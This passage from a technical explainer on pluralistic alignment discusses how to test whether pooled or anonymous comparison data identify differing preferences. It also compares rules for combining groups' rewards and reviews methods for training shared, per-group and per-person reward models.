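Passing the check may also depend on the model's assumptions. *Irregular Identification of Structural Models with Nonparametric Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2020) points out that assuming less cannot increase the information. If the information is zero in a restrictive model, it is therefore also zero in any more general model that contains it, but positive information may fall to zero in the more general model.

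Neural reward models need a different version of the check. *Estimating the Number of Components in Finite Mixture Models via Variational Approximation* (2024) includes neural networks among the models whose information matrix can be singular. Different network parameters can produce identical scores, so a singular matrix doesn't necessarily mean that the scores are ambiguous. The connectivity degree described earlier avoids this problem by comparing reward functions instead of parameters.

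Numerical error can also affect the results of mixed logit models. *Inference for Large-Scale Linear Systems with Known Coefficients* (2020) simulates a mixed logit model whose equations are non-singular in principle but close enough to singular to cause numerical problems. *logitr* (2022), the documentation for a program that fits these models, warns that estimates can be sensitive to the number of random draws used to approximate the distribution of preferences. The program uses 50 draws by default, so an analyst should check whether the estimates change with more.

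### Simulate two populations that differ in the target

The developer can next simulate two populations with different values of the target, apply the planned data collection to both, and run the same estimator on each. The simulation should include everything that will happen to the real data, such as deleting identifiers or discarding ties.

Suppose we want to estimate the share of people who dislike detail. In the earlier example, a population in which nobody disliked detail produced the same anonymous two-option comparisons as one in which 30% did. Any estimator applied to these comparisons will therefore give the same results for both populations, apart from sampling error.

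Researchers often simulate data from the model they are about to fit and show that the estimator recovers the parameters. This test can succeed even when the data don't identify the preferences. If the simulated weights follow a normal distribution and the estimator assumes one, it may recover their spread only because of that assumption. Some simulated populations should therefore violate the estimator's assumptions about how preferences vary.

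The developer can search for suitable populations instead of guessing. Scheid and colleagues show that, if the observed choice probabilities impose $r$ restrictions, each possible value of their target can be produced by some population with at most $r+2$ types of people. In the example of the 50–50 comparisons, a three-option share of 40% is possible if half the people have a weight of about +1.6 on formality and the other half about −1.6.

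Their algorithm tests a proposed value by alternating between probabilities that match both the data and the value, and probabilities that a population with a fixed number of types could produce. If the distance between the two sets falls to zero, the value fits. They prove that this works only from some starting points, so an unsuccessful search doesn't rule a value out. Scheid and colleagues also warn that considering only a fixed grid of preferences can make the range too narrow. In the example, a grid of weights from −2 to 2 would put the highest possible share at 42.5% instead of nearly 50%.

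*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* learns a collection of reward functions from comparisons without annotator identifiers. Its criterion is that, for every pair of responses, the fraction of reward functions that score one response higher should match the fraction of annotators who prefer it. In Fishburn's example, a collection based on either chatbot population would meet this criterion for both populations. The method can therefore reproduce how people divide on each pair, but meeting the criterion doesn't show that people who want short correct answers also want short wrong ones.

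If the estimator can't tell two simulated populations apart, the developer should repeat the simulation with many more choices. If the estimates then differ, the original sample was too small. If the estimates already differ in the first simulation, this shows only that the data can distinguish those two populations. A third population might still produce the same data as one of them, and real people may not behave like any simulated population.

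### Change which comparisons are sampled

The fourth check is to refit the model after changing how often each kind of comparison appears, which the developer can do by reweighting the existing data. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the model can reproduce the true choice probabilities with some set of scores, training on unlimited data recovers them for every pair in the dataset, however often each pair appears. If it can't, the result can depend on those frequencies.

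In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the fitted gap between A and B rose from 0.74 to 1.05 when comparisons of A with C became rare. With 10,000 comparisons in each fit, both estimates have a standard error of about 0.03, so the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

A persistent shift shows that the model is misspecified, but not why. People may disagree, or some pairs may be harder to judge than others. Different people may also have labelled different kinds of pairs, so the developer should assign pairs to labellers at random. With a neural network, the cause could also be a limit on which scores the network can represent.

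The population split over formality passes this check for any mix of two-option comparisons, because a formality weight of zero fits them all exactly. Any dataset also passes if labellers compare A with B and B with C but never A with C, because we can always choose the two score gaps to match the two choice shares. The check needs comparisons that form a closed loop, and it doesn't test pairs that nobody compared.

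### Change the assumed distribution of preferences

The last check is to change the prior, or the assumed distribution of preferences, and see whether the conclusion changes with it. Suppose one analyst starts with a 10% probability that the population is split over formality and a 90% probability that it is indifferent. Another starts with the opposite probabilities. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{split} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{indifferent} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{split})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{indifferent})} \times \frac{P(\text{split})}{P(\text{indifferent})}$$

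With anonymous two-option comparisons, the first ratio on the right is exactly 1, so even after a million comparisons the analysts still put the probability that the population is split at 10% and 90%. But if 50 people each answer the same question twice and 40 of them repeat their answer, the ratio is about 15,000, and both analysts become more than 99.9% sure that the population is split.

Analysts with different priors can agree on a wrong conclusion if they share a false assumption. For example, if both assume that repeated answers are independent, but people repeat their answers from memory, both will wrongly conclude that an indifferent population is split.

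When the data include several choices per person, the analyst can also fit the same model twice, once with each person's choices linked and once as if a different person had made every choice. Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025), in *Model fit vs prediction performance*, explain that both fits converge to the same distribution of preferences if the model is correct and single choices can identify that distribution. If people are more or less consistent than the model allows, the linked fit can account for this only by changing the estimated spread of preferences, which may exaggerate how much people's tastes differ.

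### Why accurate forecasts can be wrong about every group

Developers often judge a reward model by how well it predicts comparisons held out from training. If those comparisons are also pooled, they test the model against the same averages it was trained to match. In the population split over formality, 50% is the best possible forecast for every comparison when nobody knows who is choosing. Yet that forecast is wrong by 38 percentage points for each group when the two answers differ by one unit of formality. A model that recognised the two groups would forecast single choices no better, but it would better predict how often people repeat their choices.

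Hess and van Cranenburgh found a related problem in real data with a median of 23 choices per person. A mixed logit model, which linked each person's choices, fitted the data better than an ordinary logit by 986 points of log-likelihood. But in forecasts for new people, it gave the options they chose an average probability of 73.9%, compared with 77.8% for the ordinary logit. The mixed model's forecasting advantage disappeared at between ten and fifteen choices per person, because fitting linked choices increasingly gave more weight to explaining consistency within a person than to predicting single choices. The mixed models did better once the forecasts could use a person's earlier choices. So neither the fit to linked data nor the accuracy of single forecasts is enough to judge whether a model has recovered how preferences vary.

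*Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, measures this problem for reward models. It simulates two groups with opposed preferences over five attributes and fits one Bradley-Terry model to their pooled comparisons. The fitted weights are all close to zero. The predicted choice probabilities are typically off by about 9 percentage points for the population as a whole (mean squared error 0.008), but by about 25 points within the groups (0.06 to 0.07).

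In a separate simulation, the ratio of within-group error to aggregate error rose from 1.08 to 4.32 as the groups' preferences diverged. This ratio can be misleading on its own. If two equally large groups have exactly opposite preferences, more data will reduce the aggregate error towards zero without changing the within-group error. The ratio will then grow without limit even though the groups' preferences are no further apart.

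All this evidence comes from simulations, so it shows that a reward model can fail in this way but not how often it happens. The paper also claims that when groups have conflicting preferences, pooled comparisons cannot identify both the groups' sizes and their preferences, regardless of sample size. This is true of the paper's mirror-image groups but not in general. Under the conditions given earlier, pooled comparisons determine the whole distribution in the 70–30 population with weights of +1 and −3 on detail.

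### What a disclosure standard would reveal

The position paper proposes that studies of how to serve people with different preferences should disclose four things:

| Disclosure | What it would reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Composition of subgroups | Whether each group is large enough to study separately | Differences in taste within the recorded groups |
| Estimated preferences within each subgroup, with uncertainty | Opposed preferences that cancel out in the aggregate | Dependence on the prior, if the analyst inferred the groups |
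| Size of the identification gap | How wrong an accurate aggregate model could be about groups | Populations that the analyst didn't consider |
| Sensitivity to the assumed mixture of groups | Whether a conclusion about groups comes from the assumptions | Errors common to all the assumptions tried |

The first two disclosures are easy to make when the dataset records each person's group, but the recorded groups may not be the relevant ones. If half the people in every age group and every country prefer formality, separate results for each group will show only 50–50 splits.

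Outside a simulation, nobody knows the true preferences within each group, so the identification gap is harder to measure. A developer could compare the model's predictions with held-out choices from people whose group is known. Without such data, the developer could report the range of within-group preferences that fit the pooled choices, though that range may be very wide.

The fourth disclosure is the most valuable when the analyst has to infer the groups, because the assumed mixture alone can make within-group estimates look precise. None of the four disclosures covers which pairs people compared, even though this can change a reward model's ranking. Developers should therefore also publish how they sampled the comparisons and what happened when they refitted the model with a different mix of pairs.

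## Using recovered preferences to train reward models

A developer who has estimated what different people value still has to decide whether to train one reward model for everybody or a separate one for each group or person. Some decisions rule out separate models because they affect many people at once. Only one patient can receive a given kidney, so an allocation system can't follow everyone's own view of who should get it.

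| Design | What the data must identify | Data that can do this |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model, based on votes | How often people prefer each response to each other response | Anonymous comparisons |
| Shared model, based on average reward | The average reward gap, in a common unit | Choices linked to people or groups; anonymous choices if rewards depend on attributes in a known way |
| Shared model that protects the worst-off | Each group's reward gaps | Choices linked to people or groups |
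| One model per group | Each group's reward gaps, and which group a user belongs to | The same, plus a few choices by each user or a known characteristic |
| One model per person | Each user's own reward gaps | Several choices by each user, plus many choices by other people |

Personal reward models need the most data about each user, but unlike a shared model based on average reward, they don't require comparing the strength of different people's preferences.

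### Combining rewards in a shared model

In an earlier example, one group valued three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group valued them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward. A developer who cared most about the worst-off group might instead use a max-min rule, which picks the response whose lowest reward is highest. As the example of Anna and Ben showed, the result then depends on the level of each group's rewards, which choices don't reveal:

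| Change to the rewards | Lowest reward from the first response | From the second | From the third | Max-min choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 4 | Third |
| Add 5 to all of the second group's rewards | 6 | 1 | 4 | First |
| Add 5 to all of the first group's rewards | 3 | 6 | 4 | Second |

The average ranks the second response highest in every row.

As noted earlier, Shirali and colleagues show that only weighted sums of rewards are consistent in this way. The argument is short if we require the trained system itself to stay the same. Let $f(r)$ combine the list $r$ of all groups' rewards for a response into one number. With the usual penalty on moving away from the starting model, the best system depends on differences in $f$ between responses. These differences must not change when we add any list of constants $c$, one for each group:

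$$f(a+c) - f(b+c) = f(a) - f(b)$$

Setting $b$ to zero and writing $g(r) = f(r) - f(0)$ gives $g(a+c) = g(a) + g(c)$. The only continuous functions with this property are weighted sums, so $f$ must be affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant.

The result requires $f$ to use only the rewards for the response it evaluates. It also assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy, which makes the unit of reward known. If the unit were unknown as well, the average would fail the same test, as it did for the two travellers choosing a holiday cottage.

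The result also doesn't establish what the weights should be. Shirali and colleagues favour equal weights and think any others need a strong justification, but they accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

### What supporters of max-min can answer

Supporters of max-min can measure each group's reward relative to a baseline, such as its reward from a randomly chosen response, so that any constant added to the group's rewards cancels. Such a rule also uses the rewards for other responses, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Shirali and colleagues note the same exception for the Borda count, the average win rate that standard training follows.

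The baseline affects the outcome. The table applies several rules to the three-response example, where the system may give different responses on different occasions.

| Rule | Responses given | First group's average reward | Second group's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward | Second | 1 | 9 |
| Highest minimum gain over a random response | First 58%, second 42% | 3.9 | 5.5 |
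| Smallest maximum shortfall from a group's favourite | First 45%, second 55% | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Highest average, with neither group worse off than under a random response | First 53%, second 47% | 3.7 | 5.8 |
| Largest product of gains over each group's least favourite | First 50%, second 50% | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Borda count, with equal sampling | First | 6 | 3 |
| Pairwise majority vote | Second | 1 | 9 |

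The developer cannot determine from choice data which baseline is fair. The minimum-gain and maximum-shortfall rules also need a common unit for the groups' rewards. If we doubled the second group's rewards, the maximum-shortfall rule would give the first response 29% of the time instead of 45%.

A floor on each group's reward requires less from the data. Whether a group does better than under a random response depends only on its own preferences, so doubling its rewards makes no difference. However, the developer still needs a common unit to maximise the average above the floor. The product rule, which comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, needs no common unit, because doubling one group's rewards doubles the product for every possible system, so their ranking stays the same.

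Park and colleagues propose a family of rules between the average and max-min. With $N$ people, the combined reward is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} e^{\alpha r_i}\Big)$$

It approaches the average as $\alpha$ approaches zero and the lowest reward as $\alpha$ approaches minus infinity. In the example, the second response ranks first at $\alpha = 0$, the first at $\alpha = -0.1$ and the third at $\alpha = -1$. Adding the same constant to everyone's rewards changes none of these rankings, but adding a different constant to each person's rewards can change them. The developer therefore has to set the level of each person's rewards by assumption, perhaps by giving each person's least favourite response the same reward.

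Voting rules need only anonymous comparisons, but they don't account for how strongly people feel. Developers may adopt one without meaning to. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes training losses as implicit rules for combining preferences, even when the designers hoped to stay neutral.

### Who gains from a shared model

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, provide a way to calculate what each person gains or loses from a shared model. They assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that the system repeatedly chooses between two options. Let $x$ be the list of feature differences between the options, $w_n$ person $n$'s weights and $v$ the model's weights. The system picks the first option with probability $\sigma(x \cdot v)$. Compared with tossing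 a coin, person $n$ gains on average

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(\sigma(x\cdot v) - \tfrac12)\,x\cdot w_n\big] = w_n \cdot \psi(v), \qquad \psi(v) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[(\sigma(x\cdot v) - \tfrac12)\,x\big]$$

The list $\psi(v)$ is the model's impact vector. It has one entry per feature and is the same for everyone.

Suppose each decision is between two answers, which differ by one unit of accuracy in half the decisions and by one unit of length in the other half. A model with weights of 2 on accuracy and 0 on length picks the more accurate answer 88% of the time and ignores length. Its impact vector is (0.19, 0). A person with weights of 2 on accuracy and −1 on length gains 0.38 per decision, but a person who cares only about length gains nothing.

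Each entry in this example can be anywhere between −0.25 and 0.25, so the possible impacts form a square. With more kinds of comparison, they form a convex shape with more sides. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that any rule for making the decisions has an impact inside this shape or on its edge, and that a single list of model weights can reproduce that impact exactly or as closely as the developer likes. Even if a rule consults a different person each time, a single model can have the same average consequences for everyone.

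Each person's gain is a weighted sum of the entries of $\psi$, so finding the best impact is a linear programming problem. The developer can add a floor for each person and still solve the problem with standard methods. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the solution also maximises a weighted sum of people's rewards, with extra weight for those whose floor is binding. Max-min is a special case in which the developer sets everyone's floor at the highest level they can all reach together.

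So a rule that protects the worst-off can choose an outcome that also maximises a weighted sum, though the weights depend on everyone's preferences and on the available options. But the weights alone may not be enough to build the system. In the three-response example, every mixture in the table maximises a sum with weights of 55% on the first group and 45% on the second. The first two responses tie under those weights, so the developer also has to specify how often to give each.

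### Weighting the labels

Standard training can produce the average preferences if the developer controls whose labels it uses. In the 70–30 population, where the weights on detail were 1 and −3, the average weight is −0.2, but pooled training gives 0.10 when two answers differ by one unit. Suppose the developer knows who gave each label and takes 59% of the labels from the majority and 41% from the minority. The share choosing the more detailed answer is then

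$$0.59\,\sigma(1) + 0.41\,\sigma(-3) \approx 0.45 = \sigma(-0.2)$$

and training gives the correct weight. When the answers differ by two units, the majority should supply 45% of the labels instead.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this kind of weighting can produce model weights $v$ exactly when, for every comparison, $x \cdot v$ lies between the lowest and highest values of $x \cdot w_n$ in the population. Any weighted average of people's preferences meets this condition. But the right proportions vary between comparisons, and the developer can calculate them only after estimating everyone's preferences. The theorem therefore shows what standard training can produce once those preferences are known, but it doesn't provide a new way to discover them.

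With anonymous data, the developer cannot change the mix of people behind each comparison. The population's choice shares then determine the value of $x \cdot v$ for every comparison. Two lists of weights that reproduce all the shares can differ only in directions that affect no comparison, so there is at most one solution in the identifiable subspace, which contains the directions that affect at least one comparison.

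Often no single set of weights fits all the choice shares. In the 70–30 population, for example, a difference of two units requires a weight of 0.24 instead of 0.10. When no set fits, the result of anonymous training changes with the mix of comparisons, as shown earlier. Wojtowicz and colleagues say that anonymous training is limited to one set of weights however the developer chooses the comparisons, which is true only when some set fits all the shares.

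### Results from four kinds of decision

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated individual preferences in four datasets. They compared the highest possible average gain with the gain from a random dictatorship, which picks a person at random for each decision and follows that person's preference. Nobody can benefit from exaggerating, because the rule uses only the direction of each preference. The rule also resembles standard training, since a model trained on pooled labels has the same impact as asking a random labeller each time, provided the training comparisons match those the system will face.

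| Decision | People | Features | Correct predictions of held-out choices | Majority margin | Average gain lost by random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 77 | 5 | 87.8% | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Language-model responses | 2,387 | 15 | 74.5% | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 19 | 7 | 79.5% | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 200 | 20 | 60.1% | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The majority margin is the average difference between the shares of people on the two sides of a decision. For kidneys and trolley problems, the numbers of people are those in the test of predictions. The loss is larger where the margin is smaller. In theory, it could approach 100% if a few people had a very strong preference and nearly everyone else had a weak, opposite one.

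The trolley result is the least reliable. The researchers had to estimate 20 weights for each person from about 69 choices. The average prediction loss was 1.005, worse than the 0.69 they would have got by giving every choice a probability of 50%. Errors in the estimates can make people seem to disagree more than they do, so part of the 41.8% may be noise.

Individual estimates were much better for kidneys, where people made about 480 choices each. Adding squared features raised accuracy to 89.1%, and using the simpler model reduced the average gain by only about 1%. But people in the kidney and food datasets differed mainly in the size of their weights and rarely in the direction. These differences could come from how carefully people choose, in which case an average gives careful people too much influence.

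For language-model responses, some annotators did worse than they would from a coin toss under all three rules without floors (highest average reward, standard training and random dictatorship). Adding floors protected them but lowered the average gain, and stricter floors lowered it more. A small number of people with binding floors accounted for most of this reduction.

### Training only on agreement

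Shirali and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation can recover the average reward if someone from every type of person labels every pair. Suppose the types are equally common and $g_u$ is type $u$'s reward gap between A and B. If they choose independently, then

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose A})}{P(\text{all choose B})} = \prod_u \frac{\sigma(g_u)}{\sigma(-g_u)} = \exp\Big(\sum_u g_u\Big)$$

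If two types have reward gaps of 1 and −3, both choose A in 3.5% of cases and both choose B in 25.6%. The log of the ratio of these two rates is −2, and dividing it by the number of types gives the true average gap of −1. Standard training would give −0.45.

The developer can therefore keep only the pairs on which everyone agrees and, in the training loss, multiply the model's predicted gap by the number of types. This loss is consistent, meaning that with enough data it leads to the best system. But the filtering discards 71% of the pairs in the example, and would discard 99.8% with ten types who are all indifferent between the two options.

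Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no consistent direct loss can use the pairs on which types disagree. The result covers any loss that depends on a pair only through the probabilities that the trained and starting systems give to its responses. A disagreement contains information about each type's gap, but a single system's probabilities can represent only the average gap.

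Their alternative is to train a reward model for each type, average the models' scores and use the averages to relabel the comparisons. This method can use every label, but the developer has to train and store several models.

The researchers tested the agreement method on the language model Llama-3-8B, with three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The resulting reward model agreed with the true average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for standard training. For direct preference optimisation, the figures were 71.7% and 67.4%. However, they drew new labels for each pair until the three types agreed. Their method therefore used at least three labels per pair, while standard training used one, so the test doesn't show which would do better with the same number of labels.

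### One model per group

People's choices can help a developer work out which groups they belong to. Park and colleagues' clustering method trains a fixed number of reward models and assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices. A version for direct preference optimisation starts with random groups, then alternates between reassigning people and retraining the models.

Grouping people by their choices can create groups that don't exist when each person makes only a few choices. Suppose everyone is indifferent to formality and answers three questions about it. A method with two groups will put people who chose the formal answer at least twice in one, and everyone else in the other. The first group will have chosen the formal answer 75% of the time and the second 25%, which implies weights of about +1.1 and −1.1. A fourth question would expose the mistake, because both groups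 would split 50–50.

Park and colleagues give an upper bound on the loss from clustering people into groups. One term in the bound reflects how much people within a group differ, and more data cannot remove it. Using more groups reduces this term but leaves fewer people in each group. Another part of the bound shrinks only as each person makes more choices, and halving it takes roughly 16 times as many choices per person.

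The mixture-training algorithm of Chidambaram and colleagues avoids assigning anyone to a group outright. It begins with a system for each type and a guess at the types' shares of the population, $s_k$, and then repeats two steps:

1. Calculate the probability that each person $n$ belongs to each type $k$, given all her choices $y_{nt}$:

$$q_{nk} = \frac{s_k\prod_t P_k(y_{nt})}{\sum_j s_j\prod_t P_j(y_{nt})}$$

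2. Retrain each type's system by direct preference optimisation, weighting each person's choices by $q_{nk}$, and set $s_k$ to the average of $q_{nk}$ across people.

In the population split between weights of +2 and −2, a person who chose the formal answer two times out of three has an 88% probability of being the +2 type. Her choices therefore count mostly towards that type's system and slightly towards the other's, since either her one neutral choice or her two formal ones may have been mistakes.

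The algorithm can still stop at a poor answer. If both systems start out identical and each type has a share of one half, every person has a 50% probability of belonging to each type, so both systems receive the same training data and stay identical. Shirali and colleagues object that the method is complex and lacks guarantees, and that identifying the types requires further assumptions.

After finding the types, Chidambaram and colleagues can combine the systems for each type into one that minimises the largest shortfall across types. This is the maximum-shortfall rule from the table above, so unknown constants don't affect it, but differences in scale between types do.

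### One model per person

Few users make enough comparisons to train a separate neural network for each of them. Park and colleagues' other method, mentioned earlier, learns a small set of features from all users' choices, so it only has to fit a few weights for each user.

Suppose an existing language model represents each response by 4,096 numbers, and ten combinations of these are enough to describe people's preferences. Fitting a separate set of 4,096 weights for each of 1,000 people would require about 4.1 million parameters. Using the same ten combinations for everyone would require about 51,000, with 40,960 to define the combinations and 10,000 for people's individual weights on them.

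The error in a person's model then has two main parts. The error in the shared features shrinks as the total number of choices grows, so other people's data help. The error in her own weights shrinks only as she makes more choices. If she is nearly indifferent and the ten features vary independently with a variance of 1, then after 67 comparisons the typical error in a predicted reward gap is

$$2\sqrt{10/67} \approx 0.77$$

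even if the shared features are perfect. Park and colleagues prove that no method can avoid an error that grows with the square root of the number of features divided by the number of choices per person, unless it makes further assumptions.

Learning the features also requires people to weight them differently. If everyone weighted accuracy and politeness in the same ratio, their choices would reveal only one combination of the two. The model could predict all their choices and still fail for a new user who cared about accuracy but not politeness. Park and colleagues therefore assume that people's weights vary in every direction of the feature space.

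Under this assumption, the developer can keep the learned features fixed and estimate only ten weights for a new user. The guarantee is weaker when rewards can be large, because it contains a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward.
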